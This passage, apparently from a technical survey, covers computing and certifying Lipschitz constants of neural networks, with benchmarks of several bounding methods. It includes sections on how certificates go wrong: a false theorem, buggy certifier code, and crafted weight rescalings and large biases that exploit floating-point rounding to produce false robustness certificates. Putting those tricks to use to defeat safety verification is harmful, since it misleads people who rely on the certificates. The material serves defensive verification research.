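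For networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for a small box around an image. If *a* can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Solving it took 0.2 seconds and gave bounds 39% too high on average. Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds, and its bounds were 63% too high.

Stopping LipMIP early also gives a valid upper bound, but the bound may be loose. On the network in the table above, LipMIP needed 8 seconds for a half-width of 0.01 and 404 seconds for 0.05. At 0.1, its bound after 1,000 seconds was 102.64, about six times the bound Shi and colleagues obtained in 14 seconds.

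### Splitting the region

Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, use branch and bound on the input region itself. Their method works for every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean norm, and for global as well as local constants. ExLipBaB, by Splittgerber, extends it from ReLU to all continuous piecewise linear activation functions, such as MaxMin and max-pooling. It works as follows:

1. Find the undecided neurons. The method writes each neuron's input as a linear formula in x for as long as the neurons before it are fixed. For each undecided neuron it introduces a new variable with its own range.
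2. Bound the region by the norm of U from the interval Jacobian. If no neuron is undecided, compute the exact norm of the Jacobian instead.
3. Take the subregion with the largest bound. Choose an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one, and split the subregion according to the state of this neuron. All earlier layers are affine there, so the cut is flat and each part is again a polyhedron.
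4. Use linear programs to discard empty parts and to check whether the new cut also fixes other neurons.
5. Compute a bound for each new part. Discard a part if its bound is no larger than the best lower bound so far, and return to step 3.

Splitting never makes a bound worse, because it replaces a slope range of 0 to 1 with a single value. For ReLU networks, Bhowmick and colleagues show that a region with p linear pieces produces at most 2p − 1 subproblems. Usually there are far fewer, because the method never splits parts whose bounds are below the true constant. For MaxMin, a split sets which neuron in a pair is larger, which fixes both outputs.

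On network B between −1 and 1, both neurons start out undecided. The interval Jacobian is

1·[0, 1]·1 + (−1)·[0, 1]·(−1) = [0, 2]

so the first upper bound is 2. The method then splits the interval at x = 0, where the first neuron switches. For x > 0 the first neuron is on, and step 4 finds that −x is negative, so the second is off. The slope is exactly 1. For x < 0 the first neuron is off, the second is on, and the slope is (−1)·(−1) = 1. Neither part has an undecided neuron, so the upper and lower bounds are both 1 and the computation ends after one split.

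The inequalities x > 0 and x < 0 must be strict. If the first part included x = 0, that single point would leave the second neuron undecided. Linear programming software works with a small tolerance, and Bhowmick and colleagues warn that in very rare cases it may accept a pattern that does not occur. The reported constant can then be too large.

### What an unfinished run proves

If the computation stops early, it still gives proven lower and upper bounds on the constant. Suppose one part has no undecided neurons and its Jacobian has norm 4. The remaining parts have upper bounds of 6 and 5, and the method has discarded another part whose upper bound was 3.5. The constant is at least 4, since the network reaches that slope, and at most 6, since no part has an upper bound above 6. A user who only needs the constant to within a factor of 1.5 can stop here.

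In LipBaB the lower bound is 0 until the method reaches a part without undecided neurons. Splittgerber instead starts with a lower bound equal to the largest Jacobian norm at sampled inputs. For a small ReLU network that predicts wine quality, evaluating five million grid points took 2.65 seconds and greatly reduced the number of parts in memory. The sampling did not reduce the number of splits, because the method always works on the part with the largest bound and would not have reached the discarded parts.

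The upper bound often falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For a network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, LipBaB's first Euclidean bound was 139.8, after 0.2 seconds. After 19 seconds the bound was 30.7, which LipBaB could guarantee was at most twice the true constant. After 79 seconds it found the exact value, 19.5.

### Running times and the size of the region

Splittgerber measured the effect of region size on another wine-quality network, with layer sizes 11, 24, 24 and 1 and MaxMin activations. The boxes are centred at the origin, and the constants are for the Euclidean norm:

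| Half-width of the box | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| whole input space | 4.23 | 377 s |

The constant cannot decrease as the box grows, since each box contains all the smaller ones. Computing it on the smallest box took about 1/74 of the time needed for the whole space, but the constant was only 22% lower. For this network, the main benefit of a small region was therefore the shorter running time.

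The size of a network does not reliably predict how long the computation will take. A ReLU network with the same layer sizes had not finished after 12 hours. The number of possible patterns does not reliably predict the time either. Although 48 ReLU neurons allow 2⁴⁸ patterns and 24 MaxMin pairs only 2²⁴, MaxMin networks took longer in two other tests. On data about the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons took 21 seconds and its MaxMin counterpart took 358. For networks that predict bicycle rentals, with hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 neurons, the ReLU version took almost 11 hours and the MaxMin version had not finished after 24. Splittgerber expects the method to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure.

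### Outside the region

A local constant does not bound the change in output between two inputs unless both lie in the region. Network C has constant 1 between 0.6 and 0.8, however high or steep the spike at 0.5 is. An input moved from 0.6 to 0.5 reaches the edge of the spike, where the slope is 1,001.

A certified radius from a local constant therefore cannot extend beyond the region. If K bounds the Lipschitz constant on a ball of radius R around an input, the certified radius is the smaller of R and the margin divided by K. Suppose the margin is 1 and the Lipschitz bounds are those in the last column of the table for the method of Shi and colleagues. A half-width of 0.05 certifies a radius of only 0.05, although 1/15.82 is 0.063. A half-width of 0.1 certifies 1/16.30, or 0.061. At a half-width of 0.2, the certified radius drops to 0.031 because the bound is much larger. The best region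 is usually one whose radius is close to the radius it certifies.

If a set of boxes covers a larger convex region, the largest of their local bounds is valid for the whole region, since the straight line between any two inputs in the region passes only through these boxes. But halving the width of the boxes in every direction multiplies their number by 2^d, where d is the input dimension. For a 784-pixel image, this factor is about 10²³⁶. ExLipBaB reduces this problem by cutting only where a neuron switches.

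In control, the inputs can leave the region. A bound on how much a robot's predicted state changes may hold for a box of states, but a planner feeds each prediction back into the network. After a few steps the state may be outside the box, so planning also requires a proof that every state along the plan stays inside.

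## How a computed certificate can be wrong

All the certified bounds above rest on theorems, but a user receives a number computed by a program. That number is a valid bound only if the theorem is true, the program computes what the theorem requires, and the deployed network behaves like the network in the theorem. Each of these conditions has failed in published work.

### Norms that come out too small

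The product bound needs a number at least as large as each layer's spectral norm, but the power method approaches that norm from below and can stop far short of it. Suppose W multiplies the two coordinates by 3 and 1, and the method starts from the direction (0.001, 1). Each step multiplies the ratio of the first coordinate to the second by 9:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
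| Estimate | 1.0000 | 1.0003 | 1.03 | 1.94 | 2.97 |

A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.1% would stop after one step and return 1.0003, a third of the true norm. If the starting vector is exactly (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 forever.

Such unlucky starts are rare, but an ordinary start also underestimates the largest singular value when the two largest are close. With singular values of 3 and 2.9 and the starting direction (1, 1), ten steps give 2.98 instead of 3. In a network with ten such layers, the product of the estimates would be 6.5% too small.

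Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it gives a sound bound at whatever step it stops. For the first matrix it gives 3.162, then 3.009, then 3.00006. The first value is the Frobenius norm, which is usually a poor bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that simple formulas of this kind overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 on trained classifiers, which makes the product of the layer norms 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large.

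The power method is still useful during training. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to penalise the product bound of a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. A slightly low estimate makes the training penalty slightly too weak, but the same error in a certificate for the finished network could make the guarantee false.

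### Solutions that violate their constraints

Semidefinite solvers stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance, but LipSDP's proof requires that the matrix M have no positive eigenvalue. For network A, suppose a solver returns ρ = 0.9999 with both multipliers equal to 1. The largest eigenvalue of M is then about 0.00007, which would fall within many tolerances. The resulting bound is √0.9999, or about 0.99995, which is below the true constant of 1.

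One can repair the bound after the solver has finished. If the largest eigenvalue of M is at most e > 0, LipSDP's inequality holds up to an error of e(‖Δx‖² + ‖q‖²). The slopes of the neurons lie between 0 and 1, so ‖q‖ is at most ‖W₁‖‖Δx‖. For one hidden layer, a valid bound is therefore

√(ρ + e(1 + ‖W₁‖²))

For network A this gives 1.00005. The multipliers must be nonnegative, and the program must round e and ‖W₁‖ upwards.

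The same correction works when a solver stops without converging, though the bound may then be too large to be useful. Without the correction, the output of an unconverged run does not prove a bound. In Splittgerber's tests, LipSDP did not converge on the ReLU network for bicycle rentals, either with one multiplier per neuron or with one per layer.

### Derivatives at a kink

Sampling methods rely on Jacobians that software computes with the chain rule. For ReLU's derivative at 0, PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, uses the value 0. Jordan and Dimakis show how this can go wrong with the function

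2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This function equals x for every input, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, PyTorch sets both ReLU derivatives to 0 and returns a derivative of 2. Using this value as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would give twice the true constant.

A valid answer must belong to the generalised Jacobian, the matrix version of the Clarke subdifferential. In the example, this set contains only 1, the slope on both sides of 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that if the network is in general position, the chain rule returns a member of this set, whichever value between 0 and 1 the software uses for ReLU's derivative at 0.

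A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every set of k neurons, the points where all k switch (receive exactly 0) form a finite union of (d − k)-dimensional polytopes. If k is greater than d, there must be no such points. With two inputs, for example, two neurons may switch together only at isolated points, and three may never switch together. The function above violates the condition because it has one input and two neurons that both switch at 0.

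Networks without biases violate the condition whenever they have more neurons than inputs, because all their neurons receive 0 when the input is 0. Network B is an example, and PyTorch's rule gives it slope 0 at x = 0 instead of the correct slope, 1. For a lower bound, it is enough to check that no neuron receives exactly 0 at the chosen input, because the network is then differentiable there.

### A theorem that was false

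LipSDP's valid form uses the inequality q(p − q) ≥ 0 for each neuron. The "network" variant, in which Fazlyab and colleagues added multipliers for pairs of neurons, also uses this inequality for each pair i and j:

(qᵢ − qⱼ)·((pᵢ − pⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)) ≥ 0

This would be true if the p's were the inputs of the two neurons and the q's their outputs, because both neurons apply the same activation function. But the p's and q's are changes between two inputs to the network, and for changes the inequality can fail. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give an example with ReLU. One neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, and the other's rises from 0 to 1. The first output does not change and the second rises by 1, so the left side is (−1)·(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper prints −2 for twice this number, which should be −3, but only the sign matters.)

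They also give a small network for which the variant fails completely. Up to the signs of its weights, it computes

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

This function roughly follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive x plus a constant, so p₁ = p₂, and the extra inequality becomes −(q₁ − q₂)² ≥ 0. That would force q₁ = q₂, so the output would never change. The SDP therefore accepts every positive number, however small, as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A more accurate solver would not help, because the exact solution is also wrong.

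Six years later, Splittgerber's tests still used this variant by default for ReLU networks. For the bicycle-rental network it gave 5,895, while the exact constant is 10,802. For a small wine-quality network it gave 1.30. The exact constant is 1.74, and the valid version with one multiplier per neuron gave 1.84. On other networks the invalid variant gave plausible values, such as 11.22 for the abalone data, where the exact constant is 11.21, but no theorem guarantees that its result is an upper bound.

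Sampling can expose an error of this kind. On the wine network, Splittgerber's grid search found a slope of 1.677, which refutes the bound of 1.30. Comparing each certified bound with an empirical estimate is therefore a useful check, although passing it does not prove the bound.

### Bugs and verified code

A bug in the code can also make a certificate wrong, even if the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs in an existing certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. The first is in its power method. After each step, the program divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, where the added term prevents division by zero. If the weights are small, the length can be below 10⁻⁹, which makes the estimated norm much too small.

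To exploit this bug, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves both the function and the true product bound essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that the network classified 98.42% of the test images correctly and would still do so after any change to the image of Euclidean length up to 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

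The second bug was that the program compared the highest score only with lower scores, ignoring ties. If all the scores were equal, it had nothing to compare, so it certified the prediction at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.

To rule out errors like these, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that if the program certifies an output for a radius ε, then any input that produces this output is assigned the same class as every input within ε of it. The proof covers the code that bounds the layer norms by Gram iteration, multiplies these bounds, and compares the scores. On the digit classifier, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, while the earlier certifier certified 95.76%.

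The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, such as that the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. It applies only to fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

### Rounding in the network

Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant digits, so near one million its numbers lie 1/16 apart. Suppose a program computes

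(x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000

In exact arithmetic, this function is x, which has Lipschitz constant 1. In float32, it rounds x to a multiple of 1/16, so an input just below 1/32 gives 0 and one just above gives 1/16, however close together the inputs are. Increasing the Lipschitz bound cannot account for the jumps in this step function.

Rounding can also affect the certifier. Tobler and colleagues built a two-neuron network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest ordinary float32 numbers. The certifier of Leino and colleagues computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for it and certified all its outputs at every radius. The verified program uses exact fractions, so it avoids this error, but the network it certifies still rounds.

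One might hope that the looseness of the product bound would make up for such small errors. Murray tested this on the verified certifier, using networks for handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The search started from a test image, crossed a decision boundary with a standard attack, and then moved back towards the boundary. For each network it found 30 certified inputs whose class changed within the certified radius when the network ran in floating point. The radii depended strongly on the format:

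| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images in float32 at the usual radii for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3. The rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the check comfortably, but the certifier does not check that either of these conditions holds.

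An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled it with biases in the output layer. As in the staircase example, subtracting the large number leaves its rounding errors behind. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images because biases do not affect the product bound. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another valid image within the radius of 0.3 that received a different class. The same attack refuted 204 certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the photograph network. The search can miss examples, so more certificates may be wrong.

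### A check that allows for rounding

Murray's corrected check keeps the Lipschitz bound for exact arithmetic and handles the rounding errors separately. Let m be the margin that the floating-point network computes at x, and let K bound the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. The prediction is safe within ε if, for every rival class,

m − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the computed margin m at x, so the exact margin there is at least m − E₁. Moving to another input within ε lowers the exact margin by at most Kε. E₂ bounds the rounding error at every such input, so the margin the network computes there is at least m − E₁ − Kε − E₂.

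To find E₁ and E₂, the method bounds, layer by layer, how far the computed output can be from the exact one. A layer can multiply the error in its input by slightly more than its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of the input. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

A computed sum of n products can be wrong by up to (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32 and 2⁻¹¹ for float16. With 784 inputs, this factor is 0.005% in float32 and 47% in float16. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 350% in float16. These are worst cases, but a proof has to allow for them. The corrected method certified no images in float16 and lost no certificates in float64.

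In float32, the drop in certified test images depended on the task. The table gives the percentage certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 to measure its rounding errors and the sizes of its hidden outputs. These measurements give tighter limits on E₁ and E₂.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
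| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Characters (EMNIST-ByClass) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The networks for characters and photographs have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference. The photographs are longer vectors than the characters. Their average length is 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the characters, and larger inputs allow larger rounding errors. The corrected check rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found.

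It also computes the layer norms much faster. The verified program took 19 hours for the photograph network because it runs Gram iteration on exact fractions. Murray runs the iteration in float64 and adds a proven limit on the rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds, and the resulting bounds agreed with the exact-fraction bounds to within 4 parts in 100 billion per layer.

Murray checked the theorems with the proof assistant Rocq, taking standard properties of the spectral norm as axioms. Murray's certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python with no formal proof, so it could still have a bug like those in the earlier certifier. The Dafny program's code is verified, but its theorem ignores rounding in the network. Murray's theorem assumes standard rounding, whereas TensorFlow replaces the smallest float32 numbers with zero. Murray therefore ran the networks in other software and derived a correction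 for libraries like TensorFlow, but the correction has not been checked in Rocq.

Another approach is to verify only the program that checks finished certificates. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in the proof assistant Lean. External solvers can search for tight bounds by any method, and a checker in Lean then repeats the steps needed to confirm the bounds. An error in the solver can leave the user without a certificate, but the checker will not accept a false one as long as its own assumptions hold.

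## How large the gap is on trained networks

A certified bound for a trained network can exceed the target function's constant for two reasons. The network may really be steeper than the target, or the proof may overstate how steep the network is. An empirical estimate can also be too low, because the search may miss the steepest inputs. As ratios, these errors are:

- fitting error = network's constant / target's constant
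- sampling error = network's constant / empirical estimate
- certification error = certified bound / network's constant

The gap is the sampling error times the certification error, because the network's constant cancels. Separating the two errors requires the exact constant, which is available only for small networks.

### A target with a known constant

Splittgerber trained networks on samples of |x|, whose constant is 1, without limiting their slopes. ExLipBaB then computed each network's exact global constant. The table gives averages over 20 random initialisations:

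| Activation | Exact constant | LipSDP | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.15 | 1.62 | 3.12 |
| GroupSort | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.62 |

For the ReLU networks, the fitting error was 1.15 and the certification error of the product bound was about 2.7. The networks were on average only 15% steeper than |x|, but someone who knew only the product bound might think that training had made them three times as steep. Some of the certification error would remain even after a perfect fit, since network A computes |x| exactly and still has a product bound of 2.

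The GroupSort networks' constants averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so some of these networks must have been flatter than |x| and others steeper. Both network types had the same average test error, 0.11.

The LipSDP figure for ReLU is not a certified bound, because it comes from the "network" variant, whose theorem is false. The figure and its standard deviation of 0.32 are also identical to those for the GroupSort product bound, which suggests a copying error. The GroupSort figure is probably the correct one, because Splittgerber also describes that bound in the text as 60% too high.

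### Networks trained on tabular data

The same paper compares the bounds on networks trained on ordinary data, again without limits on their slopes. All figures are for the Euclidean norm and the whole input space:

| Data | Hidden layers | Activation | Product bound | LipSDP | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 16, 16 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 |
| Abalone age | 16, 16 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 |
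| Wine quality | 12, 12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Wine quality | 12, 12 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 |
| Wine quality | 24, 24 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 |
| Bicycle rentals | 20, 16, 8 | ReLU | 30,848 | no valid bound | 10,802 |
| Bicycle rentals | 20, 16, 8 | MaxMin | 13,145 | 9,946 | not found in 24 hours |

On the networks whose exact constant is known, the product bound was 1.3 to 3.4 times the exact constant. The LipSDP bound was within about 11% of it on four networks, although the near-exact result for the abalone ReLU network again comes from the invalid variant. On the abalone MaxMin network, the LipSDP bound was almost twice the exact constant. A user without the exact value could not have known that this bound was so much looser than the others.

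Comparing two networks by their bounds can also be misleading. The two abalone networks predict equally well on test data. The ReLU network is 2.5 times as steep as the other, but their product bounds differ by a factor of only 1.4. For the smaller wine networks, the product bound is higher for the ReLU network even though the MaxMin network has the larger constant.

The bicycle networks probably output raw rental counts, which would explain their large constants. Changing the units multiplies the bound and the constant by the same factor, so one can still compare the certification errors of different networks.

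### Similar gaps with different causes

Splittgerber also evaluated the slopes of two wine networks on a grid of five million points. With these figures one can split the gap for the product bound:

| Wine network | Largest slope on the grid | Gap | Sampling error | Certification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 12 and 12 neurons | 1.677 | 3.5 | 1.04 | 3.4 |
| MaxMin, 24 and 24 neurons | 1.629 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

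The gaps are almost the same, but nearly all of the ReLU network's gap comes from the loose bound, while most of the other network's gap comes from the search. The constant is close to the sampled value for the ReLU network but 2.6 times the sampled value for the other.

The grid's five million points allow only about four values for each of the 11 inputs. Even in the box where every input is within 0.1 of zero, ExLipBaB found a slope of 3.32, twice the grid's maximum.

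### Limits on each error without the exact value

For larger networks, comparing two certified bounds gives a minimum for the certification error. If one proof gives a bound of 18 and another gives 15, the first bound is at least 1.2 times the true constant. Similarly, if a better search raises the empirical estimate from 5 to 10, the first search had a sampling error of at least a factor of 2.

*Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) compares upper and lower bounds for the same norm and region. The test case was the score for one class in an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, using the ℓ∞ norm. The upper bound came from a semidefinite program with constraints that connect each neuron's slope to the sign of its input, and the lower bound was the largest gradient norm among 50,000 samples.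 On a large box around the origin, the bounds were 14.56 and 9.69. On a box of half-width 0.1, they were 12.70 and 8.20. The ratio was about 1.5 in both cases. The upper bound took 3.4 hours to compute for the large box and 5.7 hours for the small one. A simpler semidefinite program gave 17.85 on the large box, so its certification error was at least a factor of 1.23.

The gaps were larger for networks with random weights and two hidden layers. For one such sparse network, the paper's method gave an upper bound of 0.50 on the Lipschitz constant, and sampling gave a lower bound of 0.20, a gap of a factor of 2.5. A method that needs more computation lowered the upper bound to 0.29, so the first upper bound was too high by a factor of at least 1.7.

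### Pairs of test images

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) reports much larger gaps. Bose computed Euclidean difference quotients for shuffled pairs of test images and compared the largest with global bounds. For a fully connected MNIST network, the largest quotient was 18.91, a LipSDP-type bound was 800.5 and the product bound was 2,042. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest quotient was 2.25 and the product bound was 733, about 326 times as large.

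A second experiment suggests that much of the CIFAR-10 gap was sampling error. Bose divided the test images into sets and compared all pairs within each set. For a convolutional network with a nearly identical product bound, 727, the largest quotient was 19.28, which reduces the gap to a factor of 38. If the two networks were about equally steep, the first search underestimated the constant by a factor of at least 8. Bose had concluded from the first experiment that convolutional networks have much smaller constants than fully connected ones, but in the second the largest quotient for MNIST was 27.93, so most of that difference disappeared.

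As the sets grew, the average of their maxima rose and then levelled off near the overall maximum. Bose interprets this as convergence towards the network's actual constant. But as the sets grow to include all the test images, their maxima must approach the largest quotient among those images, regardless of the network's behaviour elsewhere. Even that quotient can be far below the slopes at the images themselves, because a quotient between two distant images averages the slope along the line between them.

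*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the two kinds of estimate on a network trained on MNIST1D, a data set of 40-number signals. After 50,000 epochs, the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs was 19.39, while the largest quotient over pairs of those inputs was 8.84.

### What the gap does to a certified radius

Suppose Bose's first MNIST network classifies an image with a margin of 10. Since the bounds apply to the whole vector of scores, the certified radius is 10 divided by √2 times the bound:

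| Value used | Size | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2,042 | 0.0035 |
| LipSDP-type bound | 800.5 | 0.0088 |
| Largest quotient | 18.91 | 0.37, not certified |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing one pixel by one step moves the image by 0.0039. The product bound does not certify even that change, while the LipSDP-type bound certifies a change of two steps in one pixel. The radius of 0.37 is about 100 times the product bound's radius, but it could be false. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on that distance, so an attack could disprove the radius of 0.37 but not prove it.

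### A local estimate against a global bound

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared two types of image classifier. ResNet-110 is a standard deep residual network, and LiResNet is an architecture that keeps the product bound small. For the empirical estimate, they used gradient ascent within a Euclidean distance of 0.15 from an image. The product bound covers the whole input space. They also trained versions of both networks on images with added Gaussian noise:

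| Network | Standard deviation of noise | Local estimate | Global product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

The two figures behind the ratio of 100 million for the ordinary ResNet-110 cover different regions, so part of the ratio may reflect steeper slopes far from the images rather than the gap discussed so far. In the smaller examples, the region made little difference. The larger MaxMin wine network was only 27% steeper on the whole space than on the smallest box, and the bounds of Chen and colleagues differed by 15%. Neither result shows how much the region matters for a network with 110 layers.

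The mismatch hardly matters for LiResNet. The network trained without noise has a global constant between 22 and 37, so the errors together amount to a factor of at most 1.7.

Training with noise lowered ResNet-110's local estimate from 235 to 3.8, but the product bound rose more than fivefold. So the product bound of an ordinary deep network need not move in the same direction as its slope near the data. Similarly, when Khromov and Singh penalised large Jacobian norms during training, the test loss improved but the product bound hardly changed.

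### Depth, width and training

Khromov and Singh measured how a lower estimate and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant change in networks trained without Lipschitz constraints, using the Euclidean norm throughout. Their lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs, and their upper bound is the global product bound, so their comparisons also mix two regions, the training inputs and the whole input space.

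The gap between the product bound and the lower estimate widened with depth. For fully connected MNIST1D networks with two to five hidden layers of 64 neurons, the product bound grew roughly like the depth to the power 3.33, and the lower estimate like the depth to the power 2.03. Going from two layers to five therefore multiplies the bound by about 21, the estimate by 6.4 and their ratio by 3.3. Before training, the ratio grew even faster with depth, by a factor of about 13, because the lower estimate fell as layers were added. Training therefore reduced the widening in these networks, but did not cause it.

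Training can also narrow the gap. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, training multiplied the lower estimate by 63 and the product bound by 66. With 65,536 neurons, the factors were 40 and 10, so the ratio of the bound to the estimate fell to a quarter of its initial value.

As width increased, the lower and upper estimates both rose and then fell. They peaked when the number of parameters was close to the number of training examples, where a network can just fit all the data. For CIFAR-10, the lower estimate was 148 for a network with 5 channels in its first layer, 756 with 10, and 106 with 40. A wider network can therefore be less steep near the data, which is consistent with the law of robustness, although that law gives only a lower bound.

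The gap was largest for ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network trained on the ImageNet photographs, where it reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was already about 10²⁷ before training, so a margin of 10 would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶. Float32 numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the certificate would not cover even the smallest representable change to a pixel with a value near 1. The fitted trends imply that over the last 30 of the 90 training epochs, the bound grew about 19-fold while the lower estimate grew by only 22%.

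Here the lower estimate takes more computation than the upper bound. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for every training image would take almost as much work as training the network. Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 of the 1.2 million images.

### Evidence that the lower estimate is close

Khromov and Singh argue that their lower estimate is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope at inputs in or near the data distribution. They reason that a classifier changes fastest near its decision boundary, which runs close to the training data.

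One test used a network that separates three overlapping clusters of points in the plane. Its steepest slope was 135.8 at the 45 training points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points, while the product bound was 389.1. A grid covering a square twice as wide gave the same maximum. With only two inputs, a million points are dense enough that a much steeper region between them is unlikely, so the certification error was probably a factor of about 2.7 and the sampling error at the training points a factor of only about 1.06.

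The evidence is weaker for images. The test used ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and the 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the largest Jacobian norms. At the averages of pairs of these pictures, the norms rose by less than a factor of 2. This makes it less likely that the network is far steeper between the pictures, but the midpoints are a tiny sample of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

They also moved CIFAR-10 images with an adversarial attack before computing the Jacobian. The largest Jacobian norm rose by at most 4.5% and fell for three of the six networks. The attack is designed to raise the classification loss, not the Jacobian norm, so gradient ascent on the norm would have been a stronger test.

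Another check measured how much the estimate depends on the number of images:

| ImageNet images | Average lower estimate for ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 |
| 100,000 | 235.0 |
| 200,000 | 249.3 |
| 400,000 | 262.2 |

The estimate from 200,000 images was 10.5% below the value for the full training set, but this doesn't measure how far it was from the network's constant. Each doubling of the sample still added 13 or 14 to the estimate, with no sign of levelling off. The growth is slow, though, so more photographs of the same kind would be unlikely to raise the estimate by orders of magnitude.

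Together these results make it plausible that, near their data, ordinary image classifiers have slopes much closer to the lower estimate than to the product bound. They provide little evidence about the global constant, since nearly all the tested inputs were images, mixtures of images or slightly altered images.

### Why small networks cannot settle the question

*Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms* (Piat, Fadili and colleagues, 2022) constructs ReLU networks whose constant equals the upper bound. Every weight matrix has norm 1. The vector that one layer stretches most comes out with no negative entries, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and it points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. An input in the right direction therefore passes through the whole network without shrinking, and the constant is exactly 1, the same as the product bound. When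 Piat and colleagues searched random inputs for the largest quotient, the quality of the result depended only on the number of inputs. Because the constant equals the bound, the entire gap on these networks is sampling error. Training is unlikely to align the layers so perfectly, but the example shows that the true constant is not always near the lower estimate.

Exact results on small trained networks do not provide such a rule either. The certification error of the product bound tends to grow with the number of layers, and the sampling error tends to grow with the number of inputs. A ratio measured on a network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers therefore cannot show how much of a gap of 10⁴⁰ comes from each error.

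Published exact constants come disproportionately from easy cases, because exact methods finish soonest on networks with few relevant linear regions. Splittgerber found that data complexity seemed to affect running time more than network size did, probably because complex data lead to more regions.

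## Which Lipschitz functions a norm-constrained network can represent

The product bound of an ordinary network is usually far too large, but constraining each layer keeps it small. If every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and every activation function has Lipschitz constant 1, the product bound certifies a constant of 1 for the network, whatever the training data. Multiplying the output by L then gives a certified constant of L. However, constraining every layer is stricter than the condition in Eckstein's theorem, which limits only the constant of the whole network.

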